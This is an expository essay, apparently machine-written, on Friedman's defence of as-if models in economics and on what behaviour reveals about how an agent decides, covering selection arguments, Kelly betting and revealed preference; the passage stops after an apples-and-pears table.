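# As-if models of agents: Friedman's method and what behaviour shows about how an agent decides

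## Behaviour, decision procedures and as-if models

An as-if model describes an agent as behaving the way it would if it followed some procedure, and leaves open whether it does follow it. The agent may be a person, a firm, an animal or a machine. Economists rely heavily on such models. They treat a shopper as if she ranked every basket of goods she could afford and bought the best one, and a firm as if it knew its costs at every level of output and chose the most profitable level. Few of them believe that shoppers or managers go through these steps. The American economist Milton Friedman (1953) gave the best-known defence of the practice in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. He argued that a hypothesis should be judged by its predictions, and that the realism of its assumptions is not a separate test.

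Critics of as-if models argue that a model containing nothing true about how the agent decides may predict well for years and then fail when circumstances change. The dispute began in economics and the philosophy of science, but researchers who train AI systems also face it when they try to infer from a system's actions what goal, if any, it pursues.

### The basic terms

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent chooses the available outcome with the highest number. If someone takes coffee whenever there is coffee, and tea when there is only tea or water, then the numbers 3, 2 and 1 for coffee, tea and water fit her choices. So do 30, 20 and 10. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent chooses the option with the highest expected number, which is the sum of each outcome's number multiplied by its probability. A gamble that yields coffee or water with equal chances has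 an expected number of ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2, the same as tea for certain, so with these numbers she would be indifferent between the gamble and the tea. Mathematicians and economists have proved which patterns of choice can be described this way, in results called representation theorems.

The classical utilitarians used "utility" to mean a mental state, such as pleasure or satisfaction, and this older sense still causes confusion. In modern theory, utility is only a number that describes preferences or choices (Lehtinen 2013, *Three kinds of ‘as-if’ claims*). If someone picks coffee over tea, coffee is given a higher utility, say 3, because of that choice. The game theorist Ken Binmore uses the term "causal utility fallacy" for the belief that the person picks coffee because its utility is higher.

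A decision procedure is the causal process inside an agent that turns its situation into an action. It can be a calculation, a habit or a rule of thumb; in an old thermostat, it is the bending of a metal strip as the room warms. Taken literally, the theory of expected utility also describes a procedure. For each option, the agent assigns a number to every possible outcome, multiplies each number by the outcome's probability and adds up the products, then chooses the option with the highest total. An economist who uses the theory as an as-if model predicts that the agent will choose that option, but doesn't claim that the agent performs these steps.

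### Two drivers at a junction

Two drivers buy fuel every day for 100 days at a junction with one station on the left and one on the right. The first driver reads both price boards and goes where fuel is cheaper. The second always turns right. The right-hand station is cheaper every day, so both drivers turn right 100 times, and the model "minimises fuel cost" fits both records perfectly. On day 101 the prices swap, so the first driver turns left while the second still turns right.

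| | Days 1 to 100 | Day 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper station | right | left |
| Driver who compares prices | right | left |
| Driver who always turns right | right | right |
| Prediction of "minimises fuel cost" | right | left |

The rival model "always turns right" also fitted both drivers perfectly until day 101, when it made a wrong prediction for the driver who compares prices. The 200 purchases before then therefore favoured neither model for either driver. An observer who preferred the cost model on day 100 must have had other grounds, such as a general belief that people dislike paying more than they need to.

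Three claims about a driver are easy to run together here:

- The driver's choices fit a utility function, in this case minus the price of the fuel.
- The driver computes with that function, that is, looks up the two prices and takes the lower.
- The driver wants what the function ranks highly, which is cheap fuel.

Fitting the function, computing with it and wanting cheap fuel are separate things, and none of them guarantees another. For 100 days the choices of the driver who always turns right fit the function, although he computes nothing. Someone can also compute and fail to fit. Lehtinen notes that a person who conscientiously weighs utilities by probabilities may get the sums wrong, and then her choices violate the conditions under which a utility function describes them. The same is true of a driver who misreads a discount on one of the boards. The driver who compares prices might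 do so only because her employer checks the receipts, and if left to herself would go wherever the coffee was better. She would then fit the function and compute with it without having cheap fuel as her goal. The driver who always turns right, on the other hand, may care a great deal about money. Perhaps a friend once told him that the right-hand station was cheaper, and he has not looked at a board since. He would then want cheap fuel but still pay too much on day 101, because he does not check the prices.

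*Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List 2016) discusses an example from the economist Amartya Sen in which a person's choices differ from what they want. A dinner guest who prefers larger apples at home is offered a large, a medium and a small apple, and takes the medium one. Offered only the medium and the small, the guest takes the small one. An observer of the first choice might assign the medium apple the highest utility and infer that the guest likes medium apples best. But no fixed ranking of the apples fits both choices, since the first puts medium above small and the second puts small above medium. The guest is politely avoiding the largest apple on offer, but several explanations of this politeness imply the same choices. The guest may follow a rule of manners, want the host's approval, or have preferences over apples together with the setting in which they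 are offered. Dietrich and List think there can be a fact about which explanation is right. The explanations attribute different mental processes to the guest, and only some of them may correctly predict what the guest will do in new situations.

Theorists differ in how much they claim when they ascribe a utility function to someone. According to Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, philosophers typically treat utilities as psychologically real, while economists treat them as mere representations of the agent's preferences. The division is not strict, since Thoma (2021), a philosopher, defends the economists' reading of preference in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*. She addresses her argument even to those who want decision theory to explain choices in the everyday terms of belief and desire.

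### What an as-if claim can mean

Lehtinen takes "A behaves as if it were B" as the basic form of an as-if claim. "The driver behaves as if he minimised fuel cost" has this form. A speaker who uses it describes A's behaviour without committing himself to the claim that A is B. Lehtinen also distinguishes two virtues of a behavioural assumption. It is accurate if it describes the behaviour correctly, and realistic if it rests on the correct causes. For the driver who always turns right, the cost model was accurate for 100 days but never realistic.

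Lehtinen's main point is that people say "as if" for quite different reasons. Sometimes they know that the description of the behaviour is wrong but consider the error harmless. For example, someone who says "people behave as if they optimise" may mean that people do not behave optimally, but that the model needs some link between individuals and the market, and its result would be much the same if the individuals in it made worse decisions.

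In other cases the speaker leaves out an influence that exists but has little effect. A compact ball dropped from a roof falls as if it were in a vacuum, since the air hardly slows it. The same claim about a feather is false. Whether such a claim holds depends on how nearly true the attribution is, or at least on an argument that the omitted influence makes no difference. Gases obey Boyle's law, which relates pressure to volume, as if their molecules never collided. The molecules do collide, but for every collision that knocks one off its path, another puts a replacement on it.

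A speaker may also describe behaviour correctly by attributing to the agent thoughts that it does not have. Lehtinen's example is his own model of strategic voting, in which people abandon their favourite option because it is unlikely to win. The voters in the model receive a numerical signal about everybody else's preferences and use it to compute the probability, for instance 0.267543, that one option will beat another, with a formula that takes four pages to derive. Real voters do not do this, but Lehtinen still considers the model realistic because they do weigh the options' chances against how much they care which one wins, and the calculated numbers capture both. This defence drops the claim that voters do the arithmetic, but it still depends on the coarser claim that they weigh chances against stakes, which Lehtinen asserts without testing.

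Finally, "as if" can signal that the speaker takes no position on what happens inside the agent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends interpreting an entity's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A thermostat behaves as if it wanted to keep the room at a fixed temperature, and this description is correct even if thermostats want nothing. Binmore similarly describes a person, Eve, who chooses as though she were maximising expected utility. If Eve's preferences satisfy the theory's consistency conditions, the description is true whether she chooses by calculation, feeling or habit.

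What counts as evidence depends on these differences. Suppose that on day 100 an economist says that the driver who always turns right behaves as if he minimised fuel cost. If she means that habits like his don't noticeably affect her estimate of the town's total fuel sales, day 101 need not count against her claim. If she means that he picks the station a cost-minimiser would pick, whatever goes on in his head, day 101 refutes it. Lehtinen finds all of these uses in Friedman and therefore doubts that it makes sense to speak of a single "as-if methodology" that one could accept or reject.

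An as-if claim does not explain why the behaviour fits it. The behaviour of the driver who always turns right fits because the cheaper station happened to be on the right. Anybody who knew this on day 100 would also have known what sort of change would end the fit.

### Fresh cases and changed conditions

A prediction is out of sample when it concerns cases the modeller did not use to fit the model. If an analyst fits the cost model to days 1 to 80 and checks it on days 81 to 100, it predicts all 20 days correctly for both drivers. This check would have exposed a model tailored to chance features of the first 80 days. But it could not have distinguished the two drivers, because the cheaper station was on the right on each of those 20 days, just as before. Another thousand days of the same kind would not have distinguished them either.

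Days 81 to 100 are new cases from the old environment. Day 101 is also out of sample, but it comes from an environment in which the low price is no longer on the right-hand side. The changed conditions that matter for the debate about as-if models are new cases like day 101. The environment may change by itself, or somebody may intervene, such as an experimenter who pays the two stations to swap prices for a day.

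The distinction depends on the conditions in which events happened, not on their dates. Friedman points out that a prediction can concern past events, so long as the predictor does not know the observations. If the drivers kept receipts from the month before day 1, and the right-hand station was also cheaper that month, the receipts supply fresh cases from the old environment. If the left-hand station was running a sale at the time, the receipts test the model under changed conditions, even though they are older than all the data used to build it.

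A change in the situation helps to identify a driver's procedure only if the procedures under consideration lead to different actions in it. If both stations raise their prices by ten cents a litre, both drivers still turn right, and the observer learns nothing about how either of them decides. Even an informative change rules out only some procedures. An observer who sees a driver turn left on day 101 can discard "always turns right", but cannot conclude that she read the price boards. She may have followed the taxis, whose drivers read them, which will lead her to the cheaper station until the taxis switch to electricity.

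Whether this matters depends on what the model is for. The owner of the right-hand station wants to know how much fuel to order for next week, and expects prices to stay as they are. He can use the cost model, or just count the cars that turned in last week, without knowing how drivers decide. The owner of the left-hand station is thinking about a price cut. Suppose that 1,000 drivers fill up at the junction every day, that all of them have always gone right, and that 300 of them compare prices. According to the cost model, a price below the competitor's will bring in all 1,000, but it will bring in only 300. Friedman sets the left-hand owner's problem for economics as a positive science, whose task he describes as making correct predictions about "the consequences of any change in circumstances".

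Peter Wakker, a decision theorist whom Dietrich and List quote, makes a similar distinction. He accepts models that match only the agent's choices if the aim is just to explain and predict a limited range of phenomena, specified beforehand. If the concepts must also apply to unforeseen developments, he prefers models whose inner workings match the agent's as well. A modeller on day 100 may not know which case applies, since the record looks the same in both. When does a good fit to behaviour justify a claim about the procedure that produced it, and when is no such claim needed?

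## Friedman's argument and its appeal to selection

### The dispute over marginal analysis

Friedman wrote his essay after a quarrel among economists over how firms decide how much to produce and how many people to employ. The textbook account uses marginal cost, which is what one more unit of output adds to a firm's costs, and marginal revenue, which is what that unit adds to the firm's takings. If one more chair would cost a workshop $40, the workshop gains by making it if it brings in $50 and loses if it brings in only $30. Profit is normally highest at the output where marginal cost and marginal revenue are equal. Applied to hiring, the same reasoning normally implies that a higher minimum wage leads firms to employ fewer people.

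The labour economist Richard Lester attacked this account in 1946. He had asked manufacturers what determined how many people they employed, and they mostly pointed to demand for their products rather than wages. He also thought it "utterly impractical" for the manager of a plant with many processes to work out marginal costs and revenues for every input. In Britain, Robert Hall and Charles Hitch had raised similar doubts about pricing in 1939, after businessmen told them they set prices by adding a margin to average cost. Fritz Machlup replied to Lester that the theory had never required managers to calculate. A motorist overtaking a truck allows for the speeds of both vehicles and the oncoming traffic without measuring anything, and Machlup thought a manager could weigh extra revenue against extra cost in the same way.

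Friedman wanted to know whether experience agreed with the implications of marginal analysis. He thought both sides had argued mostly about whether businessmen consult schedules of marginal cost, which he considered largely irrelevant. He credited Lester with some evidence on the implications, about how employment had responded to the Papen plan, a German job-creation scheme of 1932, and to changes in American minimum wages. Of the other papers he lists from the exchange, only a brief comment by George Stigler discussed this evidence. Friedman thought Machlup had come perilously close to presenting the theory as a tautology, which no behaviour of firms could contradict.

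### The argument

Friedman's case against testing a theory by its assumptions can be set out in five steps:

1. A positive science aims at correct predictions about phenomena that nobody has yet observed.
2. An economist builds a hypothesis to explain some class of phenomena. The only relevant test is to compare its predictions about that class with experience, and it fails if experience contradicts them often, or more often than it contradicts a rival's.
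3. An important hypothesis explains much by little. It leaves out nearly all the circumstances of the case, so its assumptions always misdescribe reality.
4. Nobody can tell whether a misdescription matters by looking at the assumption. It matters if it spoils the predictions, given how accurate they need to be for the purpose in hand.
5. To ask whether the assumptions are realistic enough is therefore to ask whether the predictions are good enough. The two supposed tests are one test.

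If this is right, Lester's interviews could not count against the theory, because economists had built it to predict what happens in markets, not what managers say about their reasoning. Friedman compares interviewing managers to asking octogenarians how they account for their long lives. He accepts that interviews can suggest new hypotheses, especially where predictions have gone wrong, but considers them almost useless as tests. Paul Samuelson, Herbert Simon and Daniel Hausman later objected to setting evidence aside in this way.

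Friedman argues that a fully realistic theory is hopeless. Such a theory of the wheat market would have to include the colour of each trader's eyes, the number of people in his family and the chemistry of the soil. He concedes that this is partly a straw man, since his critics only want assumptions more realistic than the present ones. But he asks why it is worse to neglect businessmen's costs than the colour of their eyes. His answer is that costs make more difference to what businessmen do, and that an economist can only find this out by comparing predictions made with and without each factor.

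The philosopher of economics Uskali Mäki, in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions*, objects that this treats two ways of being unrealistic as one. Every theory has to leave things out, such as wheat traders' eye colour, but it doesn't have to include false statements, such as that the traders maximise their returns when they don't. The wheat example justifies only omissions, so to defend the maximisation hypothesis Friedman has to rely on the claim that its falsity doesn't make the predictions less accurate.

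### From falling bodies to firms

Friedman's example is a ball dropped from a roof, which falls as if in a vacuum. In a vacuum, a dropped body falls *s* = ½*gt*² feet in *t* seconds, where *g* is about 32, so it takes two seconds to fall 64 feet. A real ball takes almost exactly as long, although the air presses on it with about 15 pounds per square inch. Friedman calls it foolish to ask whether 15 is close enough to zero judging by the number alone, because at the same pressure the formula works for the ball but not for a feather.

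He then considers a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet. The air is thinner there, so the assumption of a vacuum is closer to the truth than it was on the roof, but the formula is less accurate. It implies that the ball takes 25 seconds to fall the first 10,000 feet and is then moving at 800 feet per second and still accelerating. In reality, air resistance grows with speed until the ball stops accelerating, well before it reaches the ground. Someone who judged the formula by how realistic its assumption was would have trusted it more in the aeroplane than on the roof.

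The example is a good argument against relying on the barometer alone, but a weaker one against checking assumptions at all. Someone who knows how the effect of air resistance depends on shape, weight and speed can work out beforehand that it will hardly slow the ball from the roof but will slow the feather a great deal. Friedman accepts that physics has a more general theory that permits such calculations, but he insists that the assumption is false for a feather because the formula doesn't work, and not the other way round. That may describe how people first discovered the formula's limits. But someone deciding whether to use the formula for an object that nobody has dropped needs to judge the assumption first and infer from it whether the formula will work. Mäki, who builds on work by Alan Musgrave, suggests restating the assumption as "the effect of the air is negligible for this purpose".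 Physicists know that there is air around the ball, but they need the restated assumption to be true.

Friedman constructed his next example as an analogue of hypotheses in the social sciences. He suggests that the leaves on a tree are positioned as if each leaf deliberately sought as much sunlight as it could get, knew the relevant physics, and could move at once to any unoccupied spot. The hypothesis implies that leaves are generally denser on the south side of a tree, but less so or not at all if something shades that side, and this matches observation. Friedman does not think it matters that leaves know no physics, because the hypothesis is only that their density is the same as if they did.

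A competing explanation is that sunlight helps leaves to grow, so more of them survive where there is more sun. Friedman prefers this explanation because it belongs to a more general theory, not because it is more realistic. That theory covers many other phenomena and has survived more chances of being contradicted. He admits that he doesn't know when the as-if hypothesis holds, but he expects this to depend on things like the kind of tree and the soil, not on whether leaves can do mathematics or move.

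That last claim becomes doubtful when conditions change. Suppose a gardener hangs a tarpaulin over the south side of a tree in July. Leaves that could move at once would be on the other side by evening, but real leaves will thin out on the south side over weeks or seasons. Whether leaves can move therefore matters a great deal to this prediction, and the gardener can work that out in advance from the growth explanation. Friedman can exclude the tarpaulin from the class of phenomena his hypothesis is meant to cover, but he needs something like the growth explanation to know that he should.

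The example of the billiard player comes from *The Utility Analysis of Choices Involving Risk*, an article that Friedman wrote with the statistician Leonard Savage in 1948. They wanted to explain why the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, someone who maximises expected utility never accepts a fair gamble, and so never buys a lottery ticket that costs more than it returns on average. Alfred Marshall had concluded that people do not maximise utility when they choose among risks. Friedman and Savage still assumed that people maximise expected utility, but they let each extra dollar add more utility than the one before over a middle range of incomes. The resulting utility curve flattens, then steepens, then flattens again, and can fit both purchases.

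Friedman and Savage expected readers to object that nobody calculates expected utilities, and answered with the example of an expert billiard player. In Friedman's retelling, we could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that he knew the formulas for the best directions of travel, judged the angles accurately by eye, calculated almost instantly and then hit the balls accordingly. Nobody thinks he does this, but he wouldn't be an expert unless he could somehow reach much the same result.

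This argument depends on the fact that a player comes to count as an expert by making shots. It gives good reason to expect him to succeed at the kinds of shots that earned him the reputation. If somebody tilted the table slightly, a player who really used the formulas could include the slope in his calculations and carry on, while one who had learnt by practising on level tables might miss for an hour. We can't tell which kind of player someone is just from knowing that he is an expert.

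Friedman then extends the argument to firms, which he considers a short step. He proposes that, under a wide range of circumstances, firms behave as if they sought to maximise their expected returns, knew their cost and demand functions, and pushed each line of action to the point where marginal cost equals marginal revenue. If someone asks a billiard player how he chooses his shots, he may reply that he simply works them out, and then rub a rabbit's foot for luck. A businessman may say that he prices at average cost. Friedman considers the two answers about equally helpful and thinks that neither tests the hypothesis.

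Mäki thinks that the comparison between the ball and the firm fails. Assuming a vacuum sets a minor influence, air resistance, to zero so that the formula can isolate gravity. The assumption that firms maximise returns corresponds to gravity, because it describes the main influence. The assumption that corresponds to the vacuum is that managers have no other motives, such as fairness, security or market share. A physicist who is wrong about the air can still be right about gravity, but an economist who is wrong to think that firms pursue profit is wrong about the main influence. The model may still predict what firms do, but something other than the pursuit of profit must then explain why its predictions are accurate.

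### What successful predictions leave open

Friedman claims less for prediction than his reputation suggests. He writes that if one hypothesis is consistent with the available evidence, infinitely many are. Suppose a government taxes a product and the price rises by the full amount of the tax. This happens if firms compete, the demand curve does not shift and the supply curve is flat. It can also happen if the supply curve slopes and either curve shifts by the right amount, or if a monopolist has constant marginal costs and faces a demand curve of a particular shape. More evidence will rule out some of these possibilities, but it will never leave only one.

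Friedman thinks the choice among the remaining hypotheses is to some extent arbitrary, though scientists agree that simplicity and fruitfulness should guide it. A theory is simpler the less one has to know to make a prediction. It is more fruitful the more precise its predictions are, the wider the area they cover and the more research it suggests. For the two drivers at the junction, these criteria conflict. "Always turns right" is simpler, since it requires no knowledge of prices. "Minimises fuel cost" is more fruitful, since it also yields predictions for other junctions. We cannot tell from either criterion what the driver will do on day 101.

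Friedman also treats a hypothesis's range of validity as part of the hypothesis. For the falling-body formula, this means stating when the formula works and how large its errors are under various circumstances. He calls this statement "an essential part of the hypothesis" and the part that experience is most likely to revise. At the end of the essay, he complains that economists have neglected the limits of their theories because they worried too much about whether their assumptions were realistic.

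His example from the cigarette industry shows what it takes to find such limits. To predict how a permanent rise in the federal cigarette tax affects retail prices, he would treat the manufacturers as if they were perfectly competitive, each selling an identical product at a price it could not influence. The same model fails for price control in the Second World War. Costs must have risen, so perfectly competitive firms would have produced less at the fixed legal price, but output increased substantially. Friedman presumes that each firm wanted to keep its market share and the prestige of its brand, and says that economists would doubtless have recognised beforehand that the competitive model didn't apply. He does not explain how they would have recognised this. The obvious way would be to know what the firms wanted, but he refuses to accept that kind of knowledge as a test.

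Friedman does accept such knowledge as indirect evidence. He notes that economists will find it more plausible than sociologists do that competition limits racial discrimination in employment. The hypothesis assumes that employers single-mindedly pursue money, and economists have seen that assumption work in many other areas. If the assumptions of a hypothesis are also among its implications for another class of phenomena, then its success or failure there counts for or against it. How much it counts depends on how closely the two classes are related.

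His discussion of basing-point pricing shows how far this goes. Under this system, sellers of a heavy product such as steel quote delivered prices as if every shipment came from an agreed place, wherever the mill is, so a buyer gets the same quote from all of them. Friedman takes from Stigler the hypothesis that firms seek returns by any means, including monopoly power. It implies that they will tend to adopt the system when there are few producers, transport is costly, demand shifts from region to region and the law forbids open price agreements. An economist who wants to predict prices can check whether basing points appear under these conditions.

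A prosecutor deciding which cases to bring under the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law, has a different purpose. She assumes that firms deliberately built the system in order to collude, and infers that its participants are conspiring. To check this, she needs letters, memoranda or other evidence that a court would accept. Friedman says that success in predicting prices clearly does not imply success in predicting whether such evidence exists, or the reverse. He thinks success for one purpose should raise confidence in the hypothesis for the other, but finds it much harder to say by how much. He therefore did not think that predicting firms' prices well is enough to establish their intentions.

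### Selection as a separate premise

Nothing so far gives a reason to expect firms to keep acting like maximisers. The five steps describe how to test the hypothesis, and a false hypothesis can pass many tests by luck. Friedman offers two kinds of evidence that firms will keep acting this way, and gives more weight to the hypothesis's track record. He writes that economists have applied it to countless problems and that experience has repeatedly failed to contradict it. But he documents none of these successes. He describes the evidence as scattered over memoranda, articles and monographs, and as part of the "tradition and folklore of a science", so readers have to take it largely on trust.

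Friedman's other evidence that businesses act as if they were maximisers is natural selection. Habit, chance or anything else may determine what a business does. If it does what a well-informed maximiser would have done, it prospers and acquires the resources to expand. If not, it tends to lose resources and survives only if someone supplies more from outside. The argument resembles the one about the billiard player, except that the penalty for failure is bankruptcy rather than a lost reputation. Selection is a factual claim about markets, and whether it is true doesn't depend on whether predictions are the only test of a theory.

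Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, had already made a selection argument that Friedman cites as similar in spirit, though its conclusion is weaker than Friedman's. Alchian begins with an objection to maximisation that he takes from Gerhard Tintner. Under uncertainty, each action has a range of possible profits. One action may have a higher average profit than another but also a wider spread, with larger possible losses. A firm can prefer one of these ranges, but it makes no sense to call either the maximum, so the goal of maximising profit doesn't determine which to choose.

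Markets sort firms by the profits they actually make, and to survive, a firm only needs to do better than its competitors. Alchian compares this competition to a race, in which the fastest runner wins even if everybody loafs. Firms that make positive profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whether they reasoned well, badly or not at all.

In his main illustration, thousands of travellers set out from Chicago and pick their roads at random. Only one road has petrol stations, and only an economist knows which. The economist can confidently predict that all the traffic will soon be on that road, although no traveller chose it for its petrol. If someone then moves the petrol to another road, travellers stranded there can drive on, and the traffic pattern changes without anybody changing course.

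The economist's prediction still holds when conditions change, but it is about the travellers as a group. When the petrol moves to a new road, the drivers on the old road run out. If each were looking for petrol, we would expect them to switch roads. Alchian says explicitly that he predicts changes in the characteristics of the surviving set of firms, not that any firm will change its own. His prediction also requires travellers on many different roads, because if nobody had picked the new road, there would be no traffic.

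Alchian also warns against treating survival as proof of skill. He borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when its two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs will still be playing, and if heirs take over from the original players, a dozen or so will remain after a thousand years. A firm's survival for a century is therefore little proof of skill unless we know how many firms started out with it. In the full version of Alchian's theory, firms also imitate each other and learn by trial and error, so they adjust faster than they would through bankruptcy alone.

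Both sides of the later debate claim the article as support for their view. According to the historian Clément Levallois, in *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists welcome it as a revival of their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of maximisation. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, take it to permit as-if models of firms that do not and cannot rationally maximise profit. The example of the travellers supports using such models for the pattern of traffic once the stranded cars have stopped.

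### What selection needs in order to work

Sidney Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, examined what a market must be like for the selection argument to work. Friedman had allowed that chance could determine behaviour. But if a firm chooses its output at random every year, a good choice this year doesn't make a good choice next year any more likely, so the market has no lasting behaviour to select. For the argument to work, firms must have habits or rules that persist. Profitable firms must also use their profits to grow, which an owner who prefers a quiet life or a large dividend may not do. Mäki adds Tjalling Koopmans's 1957 demand that anyone who relies on selection should make the selecting mechanism a central subject of the theory.

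Suppose that firms do have lasting habits, and consider a bakery that always adds 50% to the marginal cost of a loaf. If its sales fall by about 3% whenever it raises its price by 1%, this happens to be the best possible rule. When sales fall by *e*% for each 1% on the price, and marginal cost is constant at *c*, the most profitable price is

*p* = *c* × *e*/(*e* − 1).

With *e* = 3 this is 1.5 times cost. Bakeries with other margins earn less, and in a competitive town they may close. An economist who studies the survivors will find that they charge what a maximiser would.

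Flour becomes more expensive, and the cost of a loaf rises from $2 to $2.40. A maximiser raises the price from $3 to $3.60, and so does the bakery, so the as-if model passes a test under changed conditions. Then flour returns to its old price, but a nearby supermarket closes, which makes customers less sensitive to price and lowers *e* to 2. A maximiser now charges $4. The bakery goes back to charging $3 and earns about 89% of the maximum profit. Its profit is still positive, so by Alchian's criterion it survives, perhaps for many years.

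| | Flour dearer | Supermarket shuts |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a loaf | $2.40 | $2.00 |
| Fall in sales per 1% on the price | 3% | 2% |
| Price a maximiser charges | $3.60 | $4.00 |
| Price the bakery charges | $3.60 | $3.00 |

The market selected the habit for the prices it produced, and those prices were best only while customers were as sensitive to price as before. If a baker had told an interviewer "I add half to my costs", an economist could have predicted both responses. Friedman thought such an answer about as helpful as a billiard player's remark that he rubs a rabbit's foot. Bakers may be wrong about their own habits, and Friedman is right that an interview proves nothing by itself. But the answer suggests a rival hypothesis, with a different prediction about what happens when the supermarket shuts.

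### Survival and expected returns

Selection may favour something other than the highest expected returns, even in an environment that never changes. Suppose that firms can invest any share of their capital, round after round, in ventures that succeed with probability 0.6. A success doubles the stake and a failure loses it. Each dollar staked returns $1.20 on average, so a firm that wants the highest expected wealth stakes everything every time. After ten rounds its expected wealth is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 times what it started with. But it survives only if it wins all ten rounds, which has a probability of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. Out of 1,000 such firms, about six will be left after ten rounds, each with 1,024 times its original capital, and most likely none will be left after twenty.

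A firm that stakes a fixed share *f* multiplies its wealth by 1 + *f* when it wins and by 1 − *f* when it loses. Over many rounds it wins about 60% of the time, so the logarithm of its wealth grows per round by about

0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*).

This is largest where 0.6/(1 + *f*) = 0.4/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 0.2. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published the general rule for such bets in 1956.

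| Share staked | Expected wealth after 10 rounds | Wealth after 6 wins and 4 losses | Long-run growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.48 | 1.22 | +2.0% |
| 50% | 2.59 | 0.71 | −3.3% |
| 100% | 6.19 | 0 | ruin |

Wealth is measured in multiples of the starting capital. A firm that stakes half its capital has a higher expected wealth than one that stakes a fifth, but its capital will almost certainly dwindle in the long run. If firms with all these staking habits compete long enough, those that stake a fifth will end up with nearly all the capital.

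Whether this refutes Friedman depends on what he means by expected returns. In a footnote he says the term is broad enough to cover expected utility as well as expected money, though he thinks money is perhaps more applicable to firms. If he means money, selection in this example removes the maximisers. If he means utility, the survivors do behave as if they maximised the expected logarithm of their wealth. But selection favours that behaviour whatever the owners want. An owner who cares only about expected money, and calculates without error, will stake everything and almost certainly be eliminated.

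In *Evolution and Market Behavior*, Lawrence Blume and David Easley (1992) proved a related result for traders who repeatedly invest in risky assets. If all traders save the same share of their wealth, the market favours those who maximise the expected logarithm of wealth and have correct beliefs about the odds. A trader with correct beliefs but a different utility function can lose out to one with wrong beliefs, if the errors bring the second trader's investments closer to those of a trader who maximises expected log wealth and has correct beliefs. In work published in 2006, Blume and Easley let traders choose how much to save. They found that in markets where traders can insure against every risk, survival depends on accurate beliefs and patience but not on attitudes to risk.

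Selection can therefore support an as-if model, but only under fairly demanding conditions. Firms have to differ, keep their habits, and grow or shrink with their results, and no government or rich parent company may rescue the losers. Circumstances also have to stay the same long enough for the differences to affect which firms survive. An economist can then expect the surviving firms to act much as the best of the available habits would make them act, in situations like those in which they were selected. Sandwich shops probably meet these conditions better than shipyards, which make few comparable decisions in a decade and which governments often rescue. When circumstances change, the same reasoning supports a forecast of which firms will eventually remain. It helps much less in predicting what the present firms will do next month, which is usually what someone planning a tax or a price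 control wants to know.

### Instrumentalist and realist readings

Scholars still disagree about what view of science the essay expresses. Many read it as instrumentalist, meaning that it treats theories as tools for prediction that don't need to be true. Lawrence Boland defended this reading in 1979, arguing that Friedman's instrumentalism was sound and coherent and that all of Friedman's critics had misunderstood him.

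The philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene (2017), in *Revisiting Friedman's F53*, points to passages that don't fit an instrumentalist reading. Friedman writes that science looks for a simple structure beneath deceptive appearances, and that important theories have unrealistic assumptions. An instrumentalist has no reason to believe in the structure, and should not care whether assumptions are realistic. Hoyningen-Huene explains these passages by arguing that Friedman relied on the "ideal types" of the sociologist Max Weber, whom he had studied in Frank Knight's seminar at Chicago in the 1930s. An ideal type is a deliberately one-sided concept, such as the perfect competitor or the pure monopolist. Real firms are mixtures, and the economist treats a firm as one pure type or the other depending on the problem. This account fits Friedman's example of cigarette manufacturers well but his example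 of leaves poorly, since a real leaf does not deliberate at all.

Mäki doubts that the essay contains a single doctrine and finds two uses of "as if" in it. In the first, things behave as if only certain real forces were at work, as when a ball falls almost as it would under gravity alone. In the second, they behave as if certain forces existed that everybody knows do not, as with the deliberating leaves. Mäki keeps only the first use and so reads the essay as realist, though he acknowledges that this partly means rewriting it. If profit-seeking is a real force that a model of the firm isolates, evidence about managers' motives bears on whether the model is true, whereas if it is a fiction, such evidence bears at most on when the fiction will stop working.

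Hoover (2004), in *Milton Friedman's Stance*, concludes from Friedman's work as an economist that he was a realist about causes. In 1963 Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued that changes in the quantity of money strongly influence business cycles. They imagined a critic who showed that the production of dressmakers' pins had also risen and fallen ahead of the economy for nine decades, with equally good correlations. They replied that they still would not accept a pin theory of the cycle, because pins are a tiny part of the economy and they could think of no way pins might affect the rest of it. Hoover takes this as a judgement on whether the theory's assumptions are true. A defender of the instrumentalist reading can answer that Friedman's 1953 essay already allows indirect evidence from related phenomena, and that the pin theory has none. On either reading, Friedman and Schwartz would have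 rejected the pin theory despite its ninety-year fit to the business cycle.

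## What consistent choices identify

Friedman judged a utility function by its predictions. Economists and mathematicians have also worked out which records of choices a utility function can fit, and what such a fit shows about the agent. It determines some features of the utility function, little about the agent's beliefs unless the observer makes further assumptions, and nothing about the agent's decision procedure.

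### Revealed preference and Afriat's theorem

In 1938 Samuelson tried to remove the concept of utility from consumer theory. Economists had stopped believing in utility as a psychological quantity, and he argued that without the psychology, its explanations of behaviour were circular. A shopper is said to buy coffee because it has more utility for her, and the evidence that it has more utility is that she buys it. He proposed to start from purchases instead. If she buys one basket when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the first, and she should not reveal the opposite preference when prices change. Hands, in *The Road to Rationalization*, describes this as an attempt to move the theory away from mental states altogether, though economists still disagree about whether preferences are mental states. He also finds that the economists who used the theory never agreed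 on its empirical content.

Suppose a buyer spends $5 a day on apples and pears. On Monday an apple costs $1 and a pear $2, and she buys one apple and two pears, the basket (1, 2). On Tuesday an apple costs $2 and a pear $1, and she buys the basket (2, 1).

| | Cost of (1, 2) | Cost of (2, 1) | Basket bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, prices (1, 2) | $5 | $4 | (1, 2) |
| Tuesday, prices (2, 1) | $4 | $5 | (2, 1) |

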